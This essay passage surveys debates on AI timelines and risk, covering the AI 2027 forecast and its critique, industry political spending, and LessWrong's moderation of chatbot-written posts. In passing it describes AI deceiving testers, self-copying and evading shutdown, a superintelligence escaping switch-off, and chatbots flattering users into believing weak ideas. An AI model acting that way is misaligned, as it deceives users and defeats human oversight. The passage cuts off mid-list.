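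AI 2027 had the stated aim of "predictive accuracy" and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Although 2027 was the most likely year in the forecast, the later possibilities were spread over many years, so Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder (the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving) was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030. A note about this was added to the website that November.

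### How the model worked

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extended a trend that METR had measured. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, which it calls the AI's time horizon. At 80 per cent reliability, the best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes. The forecasters assumed that the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the required horizon was ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, thought it was six weeks.

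The forecasters gave a little under half the probability to steady doubling and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. They also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, which brought every date forward. With Lifland's inputs, this method gave a median of August 2027. The second method, which they preferred, started from a test of AI research skills, added guesses about the remaining obstacles, and gave a median of December 2028.

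### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecasters' account of the model. Titotal is an unaffiliated computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI and did the work in spare time. Titotal went through the code, wrote down the equation that the forecasters had described only in words, and let Lifland check a draft for factual errors.

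Critics objected mainly to the superexponential curve. If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1) from the start. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years (about 20,000 working hours), without the extra speed-up from AI doing research.

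| Each doubling is shorter by | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | 234 months | never |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months | 45 months |

In the bottom row, an AI that starts out 60 billion times less capable reaches the threshold only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the forecasters' full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved later, to 2035.

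The first column matters more for the actual forecast. Lowering the 10 per cent to 5 delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by more than a year, and lowering it to zero delays it by three years. The forecasters had simply picked 10 per cent, and in the first version of the model they gave it no range of uncertainty, though they gave one to most other inputs.

Titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, so the past data could not show which was right, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

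Titotal also ran the model backwards, which its developers had not done. The code set AI's effect on the speed of research at about 1.1 for early 2025, where 1 would mean no effect. For 2022, the model gave a value of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down. The combined curve also missed most of METR's earlier measurements.

Alexander and Kokotajlo used a graph on the *AI 2027* website to show that new AI models were keeping up with the forecast, but the graph did not come from the forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, while the model used 10 per cent.

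### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered within days, thanked titotal and paid $500 from a fund they had set up to reward people who found mistakes. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then crossed that out and said it might. The AI Futures Project published the full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

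The backward run had exposed a bug. To find the research speed-up halfway to the superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and then add 1 back, which gives about 1.9. The bug therefore made the speed-up from AI far too large. This correction alone made the median nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also earned $500. After the authors dealt with both critics' points and a few problems they noticed themselves, the median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

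The AI 2027 team admitted that the graph should have come from the model, and found a further bug in it. They also added a warning to the forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Titotal had wrongly accused them of leaving one input out of their write-up, and withdrew the accusation once they pointed out that the input was in a table.

This was a bigger correction than McIntyre and McKitrick achieved with the hockey stick, where the graph hardly changed, and it took months instead of years. It helped that the authors had published their code and promised to pay for errors, and that titotal showed them the draft. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for exactly this way of going about it. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI.)

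### What they defended

The AI 2027 forecasters kept the superexponential curve and wrote that they should have given it more weight. Their main argument, which METR had also made, rests on the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. If an AI can one day do everything people can do, at every length and at least as reliably, its horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than steady doubling.

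The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends or how sharply. Lifland tried to find out by estimating how much harder a four-hour task is than a one-hour one, and so on up to years, without checking what the estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling should take about 7 per cent less effort than the last for tasks of hours to weeks, and 30 per cent less for tasks of weeks to years. So by Lifland's intuition, which the reply calls weak evidence, the model's curve rose too fast at first and too slowly later.

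They had a better answer to the nanosecond example. A curve that starts from a much lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time because, under the theory, doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. The example therefore doesn't show that the model is absurd, but this answer doesn't justify the 10 per cent figure.

The technical dispute reflected a disagreement about whether to publish such a model at all. Titotal thought people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model" and should prefer plans that hold up however AI turns out. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid guessing. He argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess how long lawyers will be needed, and that people who refuse to give a number usually end up assuming that AI is far away. Titotal had declined in the critique to propose a rival model, expecting it to be shaky too,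 and the authors responded by challenging others to do better.

Titotal had no obligation to offer an alternative model, since the bug was an error whether or not one existed. Lifland is right that people still have to choose, but they can give a number more weight when it comes from a model than when it is a hunch, and this model's result depended heavily on a hunch.

### The dates move back, then forward

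The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, and its forecasts changed twice more. The milestones also changed. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone. The company would rather lose all of its human researchers than stop using AI for research, even if keeping human researchers meant it could have the best in the world.

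| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably 2027 |

Newspapers covered the forecast's move to later dates. One *Guardian* headline said a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said such articles contained substantial errors. When forecasters publicly correct a mistake, some readers are likely to treat the correction as a retraction.

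Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace described in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75. This shortfall does little to discredit the scenario. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time because new models had improved so quickly at programming. Kokotajlo also made a large change to an important input, cutting the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

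In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying on time horizons alone and now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work at AI companies. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagreed so strongly about the superexponential curve that their predictions differed vastly. Titotal had made much the same complaint fourteen months earlier.

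In November METR, reporting from inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. They concluded that the model's forecast had been too slow, though they could not tell why, and that actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every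 task before 2028.

### A bad model and a good guess

titotal's criticism still holds despite the new date. titotal said that the model did not support its dates, and the *AI 2027* forecasters' own corrections showed that this was right. The new date came from a measurement nobody had in 2025, not from the old model. The forecasters turned to that measurement after they had stopped trusting the old method and their newer model had missed in the opposite direction. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for judging the pace of AI well, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in part by listening to researchers at AI companies, but the old model will still have had the bug.

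Titotal confidently predicted that a "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI improves AI without needing much new hardware, would not work. That forecast now looks shakier because METR's estimate is some evidence against it, but AI that speeds research up by 1.7 times is far from a runaway process.

The new forecast has critics too. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but then reconsidered, for two reasons. Faster AI research at one company does not show that the results will carry over to every other kind of work, and people who expect slower progress dispute that they will. METR had also not ruled out that Anthropic was giving its researchers many more computers for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration.

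Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic staff's reports, in informal polls, that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would sacrifice to avoid swapping the latest AI for an older model, their answers implied a gain of only about 1.3 times, though that figure should be lower than one that compares the latest AI with no AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a middle view, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worrying that some people were overreacting.

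### Common ground with "AI as Normal Technology"

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt even very good inventions. Readers often contrast the two works. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

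The five agreed on more than their readers might have guessed. They all thought that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that it might still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade, and that nobody knew how to make it reliably do what people want. They therefore advised companies not to let AI control critical systems on its own and to submit to outside audits. They advised governments to learn to track what the companies are doing and to look out above all for a company that secretly lets AI improve itself.

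None of this required either side to change its forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, still expected AI research by AI to set off very rapid change, and Kapoor and Narayanan still did not. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which came out two months before the statement, has one section on why a "middle ground" between the two is hard to find and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to a different one. A date halfway between 2027 and 2060 would satisfy neither side, since they disagree about how change happens as well as when. Within a year, Lifland and Kokotajlo saw a substantial chance that AI would beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The policy advice has held up better than the shared expectation of a slower decade, because the advice did not depend on that expectation.

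### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and tried to get them to change each other's minds. The institute studies how to improve predictions, and its co-founders include Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments. The concerned group were all specialists in AI or existential risk, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. For about two months, the institute paid both groups to read and discuss each other's arguments and look for questions whose answers might change their views.

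The concerned group's median estimate started at 25 per cent and ended at 20. The sceptics' went from 0.1 per cent to 0.12.

These figures date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new and AI agents could do little without help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had since underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. That should make people less willing to defer to the sceptics on how fast AI improves, though not necessarily on extinction.

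Two months of effort changed the estimates so little partly because the gap was so large. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. An argument that doubled a sceptic's odds would have left the estimate below a quarter of one per cent. Hardly any argument is strong enough to close the gap, and most of the participants had heard the main ones before.

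The participants also didn't expect evidence from the next few years to settle much of their disagreement. The best question they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen later, and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics thought a prediction as extraordinary as human extinction needed extraordinary evidence, while the concerned group thought building machines smarter than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

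The collaboration weakened the common explanation that sceptics doubt the danger because they have never encountered the arguments, since these sceptics had spent two months considering them. The two groups were also closer than their answers to the usual question suggested. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, the concerned group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

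## Critics with a financial or political stake

Most people who argued about *AI 2027* wanted to get the date right, but other critics of AI risk researchers have a great deal of money at stake. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, warned that some of them might spread doubt about superintelligence for political ends. He distinguished this from intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of the subject, though he admitted that one person can have both motives.

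Baum took the comparison from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which traces a way of resisting regulation to the tobacco industry of the 1950s. The companies could make regulation seem premature without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading officials and the public that scientists had not yet made up their minds. Other industries and opponents of regulation later did the same over acid rain and global warming.

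In 2018, Baum found nothing on that scale among doubters of superintelligence, who were not paying for advertising campaigns. He thought this could change if AI became profitable and governments threatened the profits. He thought such a campaign might work better than the tobacco companies' had, because many AI experts also build AI, nobody can settle the facts about a machine that does not exist yet, and some AI companies run the search engines and social networks where people get their information. But he saw that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

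### Nine proposals

Later that year, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) proposed five ways to stop false claims from spreading and four ways to correct them afterwards.

| Purpose | Proposal | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Educate prominent voices | Brief scholars, journalists and celebrities, preferably before they have made up their minds |
| Prevent | Create reputational costs | Publicise the false statements of people who depend on a good name |
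| Prevent | Mobilise against institutional misinformation | Get customers to demand accuracy from AI companies, and employees to protest |
| Prevent | Focus the media on constructive debates | Offer reporters open questions, such as how far governments should regulate |
| Prevent | Establish legal requirements | Forbid companies to mislead, as an American court did with tobacco firms |
| Correct | Build expert consensus | Work towards agreement through research and conferences, then publicise it |
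| Correct | Address motives for believing misinformation | Affirm what people value before telling them something unwelcome |
| Correct | Inoculate with advance warnings | Explain a false claim, and why people spread it, before the audience hears it |
| Correct | Explain misinformation and corrections | Give a detailed refutation to audiences with time to follow it |

Baum expected least from the law, because the tobacco case had taken ten years and courts could not establish facts about superintelligence as rigorously. He preferred prevention to correction, though he conceded that researchers had studied prevention much less.

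Baum's example of a plainly false claim came from Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that as far as he knew there were "no projects to build an AGI" (a machine with general intelligence). A survey had found 45, including one at Pinker's own university. But Baum also counted as misinformation any claim in an open dispute that later proves false, such as one side's view on whether an AI could deceive its testers before they noticed it was unsafe. This definition is too broad for his second proposal. If researchers damage people's reputations over unanswered questions, they will punish some critics who turn out to be right.

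Baum's best evidence that the threat of reputational damage can deter misinformation was an experiment in which American state legislators made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the harm a fact-checker could do them. A fact-checker cannot look up whether superintelligence would be dangerous, however, the way they can look up what a bill contains. Baum suggested spreading the message that Pinker was "unenlightened about AI", but warned that such attacks can ruin useful relationships, make the attacker look hostile to free speech, and delight a professional contrarian.

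### What the election filings show

The money Baum had worried about arrived in August 2025, when Leading the Future began operating with about $100 million, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). The group is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to election filings reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

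Andreessen had already written about financial interests in his 2023 essay against fears of AI risk. Borrowing terms from the history of Prohibition, he divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely feared the technology, and "bootleggers", who would profit from the rules. His bootleggers included heads of AI companies who hoped regulation would keep out smaller rivals. By the same test, an investor in AI start-ups who spends $25 million opposing regulation also has a large financial interest.

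Companies and executives also funded Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

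The totals that campaigners quote should be read with some care. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million and compares the industry with oil and pharmaceuticals. But that sum includes money from both Anthropic and Andreessen, who were paying to promote opposite policies.

The spending seems to have achieved little. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races, and the industry's largest expenditure on such a race, $4.8 million, went to support a South Carolina Republican who lost. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent $250 million in total, and that where the money could have made a difference, most of it went to losing candidates. Stan (2026) reported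 in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had by then told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, because it had become "so much of a distraction".

The evidence about advertising and propaganda is less reliable. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page against the Leading the Future network, alleges that the network ran a fake activist's account that called for political violence, funded a news site whose reporters were AI programs, and paid influencers to frighten people about China's progress in AI. These are an opponent's accusations, though the page links to journalists' reports for some of them. None of the accusations is about persuading people that superintelligence is impossible or harmless.

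### How the comparison with tobacco holds up

Election filings show who paid whom, but not what the donors believed. The leaked 1998 plan to recruit climate sceptics was better evidence of motive, because the oil companies and their allies had put their aims in writing. Andreessen may have given cynically, to protect his investments, or because he sincerely believes AI is safe, which would also explain the investments. Leading the Future has made motives harder to judge by sending more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group has alleged that this breaks the disclosure rules.

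Baum was therefore right that large sums would be spent opposing regulation once profits were at stake. His expectation that companies would cast doubt on the risks has held up less well. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies keep telling the public that theirs might be. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Brockman and Sam Altman published a memo on 30 November 2026 calling for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Brockman was now asking for strict regulation after paying for a campaign against it. Baum had also allowed for companies that express concern, but this makes his forecast hard to prove wrong, since it covers both denial and concern.

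Another reason for AI risk researchers to use the tobacco comparison sparingly is that the tobacco companies were disputing an established finding, that smoking causes cancer, whereas the question of extinction from AI is still open.

### "Regulatory capture"

Amodei published his own plan on the same day as the OpenAI memo. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. In September he had said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".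 Sacks has a political stake because the administration he advises has relied on a voluntary agreement with the companies.

One argument in his accusation does not depend on either man's motives. He wrote that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million.

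Whether this counts against Amodei's plan depends on which models a law would cover. The plan's title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", suggests only the most capable ones, in which case most small companies would pay nothing. If the threshold were low, Sacks would be right. Exempting small models would have a drawback too. As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. AI risk researchers can answer Sacks by proposing a threshold and estimating the cost, without discussing his politics.

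The charge about Amodei's motives is harder to assess. A compulsory wait would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, which suggests that he is sincere, but a company that is ahead may not mind a rule that makes everyone wait. Congress would have to judge the same text whatever his motives.

### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Many critics think that AI companies gain from frightening people, and there is some evidence for this. O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) describes Altman's testimony before Congress. Altman proposed licences for powerful future systems, but "not for what these models are capable of today", and avoided questions about privacy and copyright, which affected products OpenAI was already selling. The safety commitments that companies then negotiated with the White House applied only to models "overall more powerful than the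 current industry frontier", so companies got credit for caution without changing anything they sold. O'Shaughnessy was wrong to doubt that AI would keep improving at the same pace, but that doesn't affect his point about the commitments.

Philip Ball, who calls extinction a story imposed by the industry, argues that technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of men so brilliant that nobody else can understand what they make, and that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. If so, their warnings are sincere, and it is a mistake to call them advertising. Ball's better complaint is that interviewers assume whoever builds a technology must know best what it will do to society, so they don't ask where a figure like Hubinger's 10 per cent came from.

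By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were also hurting AI companies politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House saw AI leaders as a growing liability. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despised AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Investors still bought shares when Anthropic first sold them to the public on 19 November, and the company raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A machine that could transform the economy might well both attract investors and frighten voters.

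AI risk researchers also have a stake in the debate. They receive salaries and grants for their work, and nearly all of them would lose standing if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Anyone who dismisses a sceptic for taking a salary from Meta would, by the same reasoning, have to dismiss a believer who takes a grant to study extinction.

### What a stake shows

Knowing a person's interests is useful when the audience has to take that person's word. Suppose a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Its maker's chief executive would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, so hearing the executive say "it is safe" raises the probability only to 54 per cent. Hearing the same from an independent tester, who would say so 90 per cent of the time if the model were safe and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, raises it from 50 to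 90 per cent. The executive may be honest, but the statement is weaker evidence because the executive would probably have made it either way.

On the same figures, the executive gives a warning 5 per cent of the time if the model is safe and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 80 per cent. This is why people pay attention when AI companies say they are afraid of their own products. But the reasoning fails if warnings bring in investors or favourable laws, because the executive would then give them whether or not the model was dangerous. The claim that AI risk is hype is a claim about these percentages, which nobody has measured.

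Listeners can check an argument themselves, so Sacks's point about fixed costs would be just as good if a student had made it. A critic's interests matter to an argument only when it relies on facts that outsiders cannot check, such as a company's private test results. The best reply then is to ask for the results or for an outside tester.

### Answering the argument instead of the critic

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, some from people with an obvious stake, such as Nick Clegg of Meta and Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company. They rewrote the objections as numbered premises and examined each one without asking who benefited from it. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so readers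 have reason to check the paper's answers premise by premise too.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation there too. Swoboda and colleagues found this largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They accepted that some trade-offs are real, since work on biased training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. They also found little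 evidence that companies steer debate towards the future, but this is the weakest part of their case, because O'Shaughnessy's account of the 2023 commitments gives a fairly clear example.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. Because society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, the argument goes, it hardly needs to study machines taking over. Swoboda and colleagues replied that several researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their work. If combining the work counts as careless, then every technological disaster counts as human frailty, and the argument is no longer specific to AI. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying takeover scenarios. They concluded that the argument is right about many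 serious risks but does not show that research on takeover is unnecessary.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They can decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Pinker's version was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues thought the later checkpoints were unpromising, because a machine far cleverer than humans could earn money, persuade people, break into computers and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They thought the first checkpoint was more promising, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and every developer agrees to stop. No leading company had joined the pause that campaigners called for in 2023.

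Their reply about the later checkpoints depends on defining superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. A critic who doubts that anyone will build such a machine can accept the reply and remain unconvinced. The first checkpoint looks slightly better now than it did in 2025, since Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, but this is far short of an agreement to stop.

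Swoboda and colleagues also said they were not attributing the full arguments to anyone. This kept the discussion from becoming personal, but it means no critic has to defend the premises or admit that one is false. They might have produced a better version of each argument by sending the reconstruction to Pinker or Clegg before publication, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* team.

### The statement on Anthropic

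The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed within a week.

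The signatories include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who both fear that AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction far-fetched, also signed, as did Pinker, whose reputation Baum had once proposed to attack. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Some members have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

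The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors did not, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers should be able to check these charges against the company's share prospectus, published policies and lobbying records, so the signatories' motives matter little here. Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is a judgment, and its force depends more on who makes it.

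The mixed list helps here. Anthropic could have dismissed Soares and Tegmark alone as people who think nobody should build superintelligence, but it cannot say that of Verdon. The statement also reached audiences that ignore AI risk researchers, although there is no sign in the size of the share sale that it deterred investors.

Dawkins and Scott would have asked what Verdon gained from the association. He probably gained little, because he already had a following and was not asking anyone to treat a refuted theory as respectable. The statement concerns one company's conduct, and a person can be right about that while being wrong about extinction. Readers would not conclude from it that Soares now thinks AI development should go faster.

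The larger risk comes from the accusation that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". AI risk researchers can take this to mean that Anthropic wanted weaker laws than the public needs, as the Center for AI Safety alleges. Accelerationists can take it to mean that Anthropic wanted laws that would hurt its competitors, as Sacks said of Amodei's plan less than two weeks later. Opponents of the next safety bill that Anthropic supports will be able to quote the phrase with Soares's and Tegmark's names beneath it. The organisers could have prevented this by naming the bills they thought Anthropic had weakened, but they might have lost the accelerationists' signatures.

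## Amateur theories and organisations that reject mainstream science

Pinker and Sacks can easily find readers, but most people who think they have solved a problem that AI risk researchers missed have no job in the field and nobody to show their work to. Many send it to the forum LessWrong. Physicists have received grand theories from strangers for generations, but anyone can now write one in an afternoon with the help of a chatbot, which may well call it a breakthrough.

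### How LessWrong screens newcomers

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it appears. They used to let weak ones through and leave readers to vote them down. In 2023 they began rejecting more of them and publishing the rejected ones, usually with a reason, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explained. Common reasons are muddled reasoning, elementary material about AI, and arguing against a position without saying who holds it. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compares the site to a university, which can mix beginners with researchers only because it doesn't admit everyone. The Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research run by the same team, is stricter and lets only members post directly, though anyone can read it.

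In July 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted an average closer to eight, up from less than one. Moderators had about 30 new users to deal with each morning, and Raemon thought they rejected more than half, probably more than three-quarters, for sending text that a chatbot seemed to have written. One reader asked several chatbots where to post such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

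The ten rejected posts at the top of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* in mid-2025 included a model of three-dimensional time, a plan for a new kind of economy and several schemes for making AI reason better. Moderators rejected seven of the ten under the rule against AI-written text, so the log doesn't show what they thought of the ideas.

About eight months later, Raemon reported seeing fewer stories of awakened chatbots and more experiments on the inner workings of AI models, often by people who said they were not experts but had tried to check their results. The experiments looked plausible at first glance, and the moderators disagreed about a couple of them.

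### Rules for text that a chatbot wrote

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, written in July 2025 for authors LessWrong had rejected, explains why chatbots encourage weak ideas. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the chatbots become good at working out what each user would like to hear. If someone writes like a researcher on the verge of a discovery, the chatbot responds like an admiring assistant. The paper they write together therefore reads much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Readers who have been through dozens of worthless papers stop reading at the first sign of a chatbot's style.

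*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. In 2026 *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced that rule. Authors must now put AI-written text in a labelled block, including their own drafts if a chatbot has substantially edited them. Software rejects a post if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Authors can still use AI for research and code. The moderators require the labels because they consider a post a kind of testimony. A reader may ask why the author is so confident of a sentence, and an author who didn't write it may discover that they are not confident of it.

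The moderators also admitted enforcing the old rule "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Under the new rule, the same detector checks established users' posts too. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher into the inner workings of AI models, objected that he dictates his drafts and has a chatbot tidy them up, so he would have to label several of his most popular posts. The moderators found that the detector would have passed all of them. They said authors could ask for an exemption before publishing, but that they didn't trust assurances from the new users who arrive every day. This policy is sensible when most such assurances are mistaken, but it is unfair to newcomers who are telling the truth.

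### Testing a breakthrough at home

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which a writer called eggsyntax posted in September 2025, gives authors three steps to try before they ask for anyone's attention:

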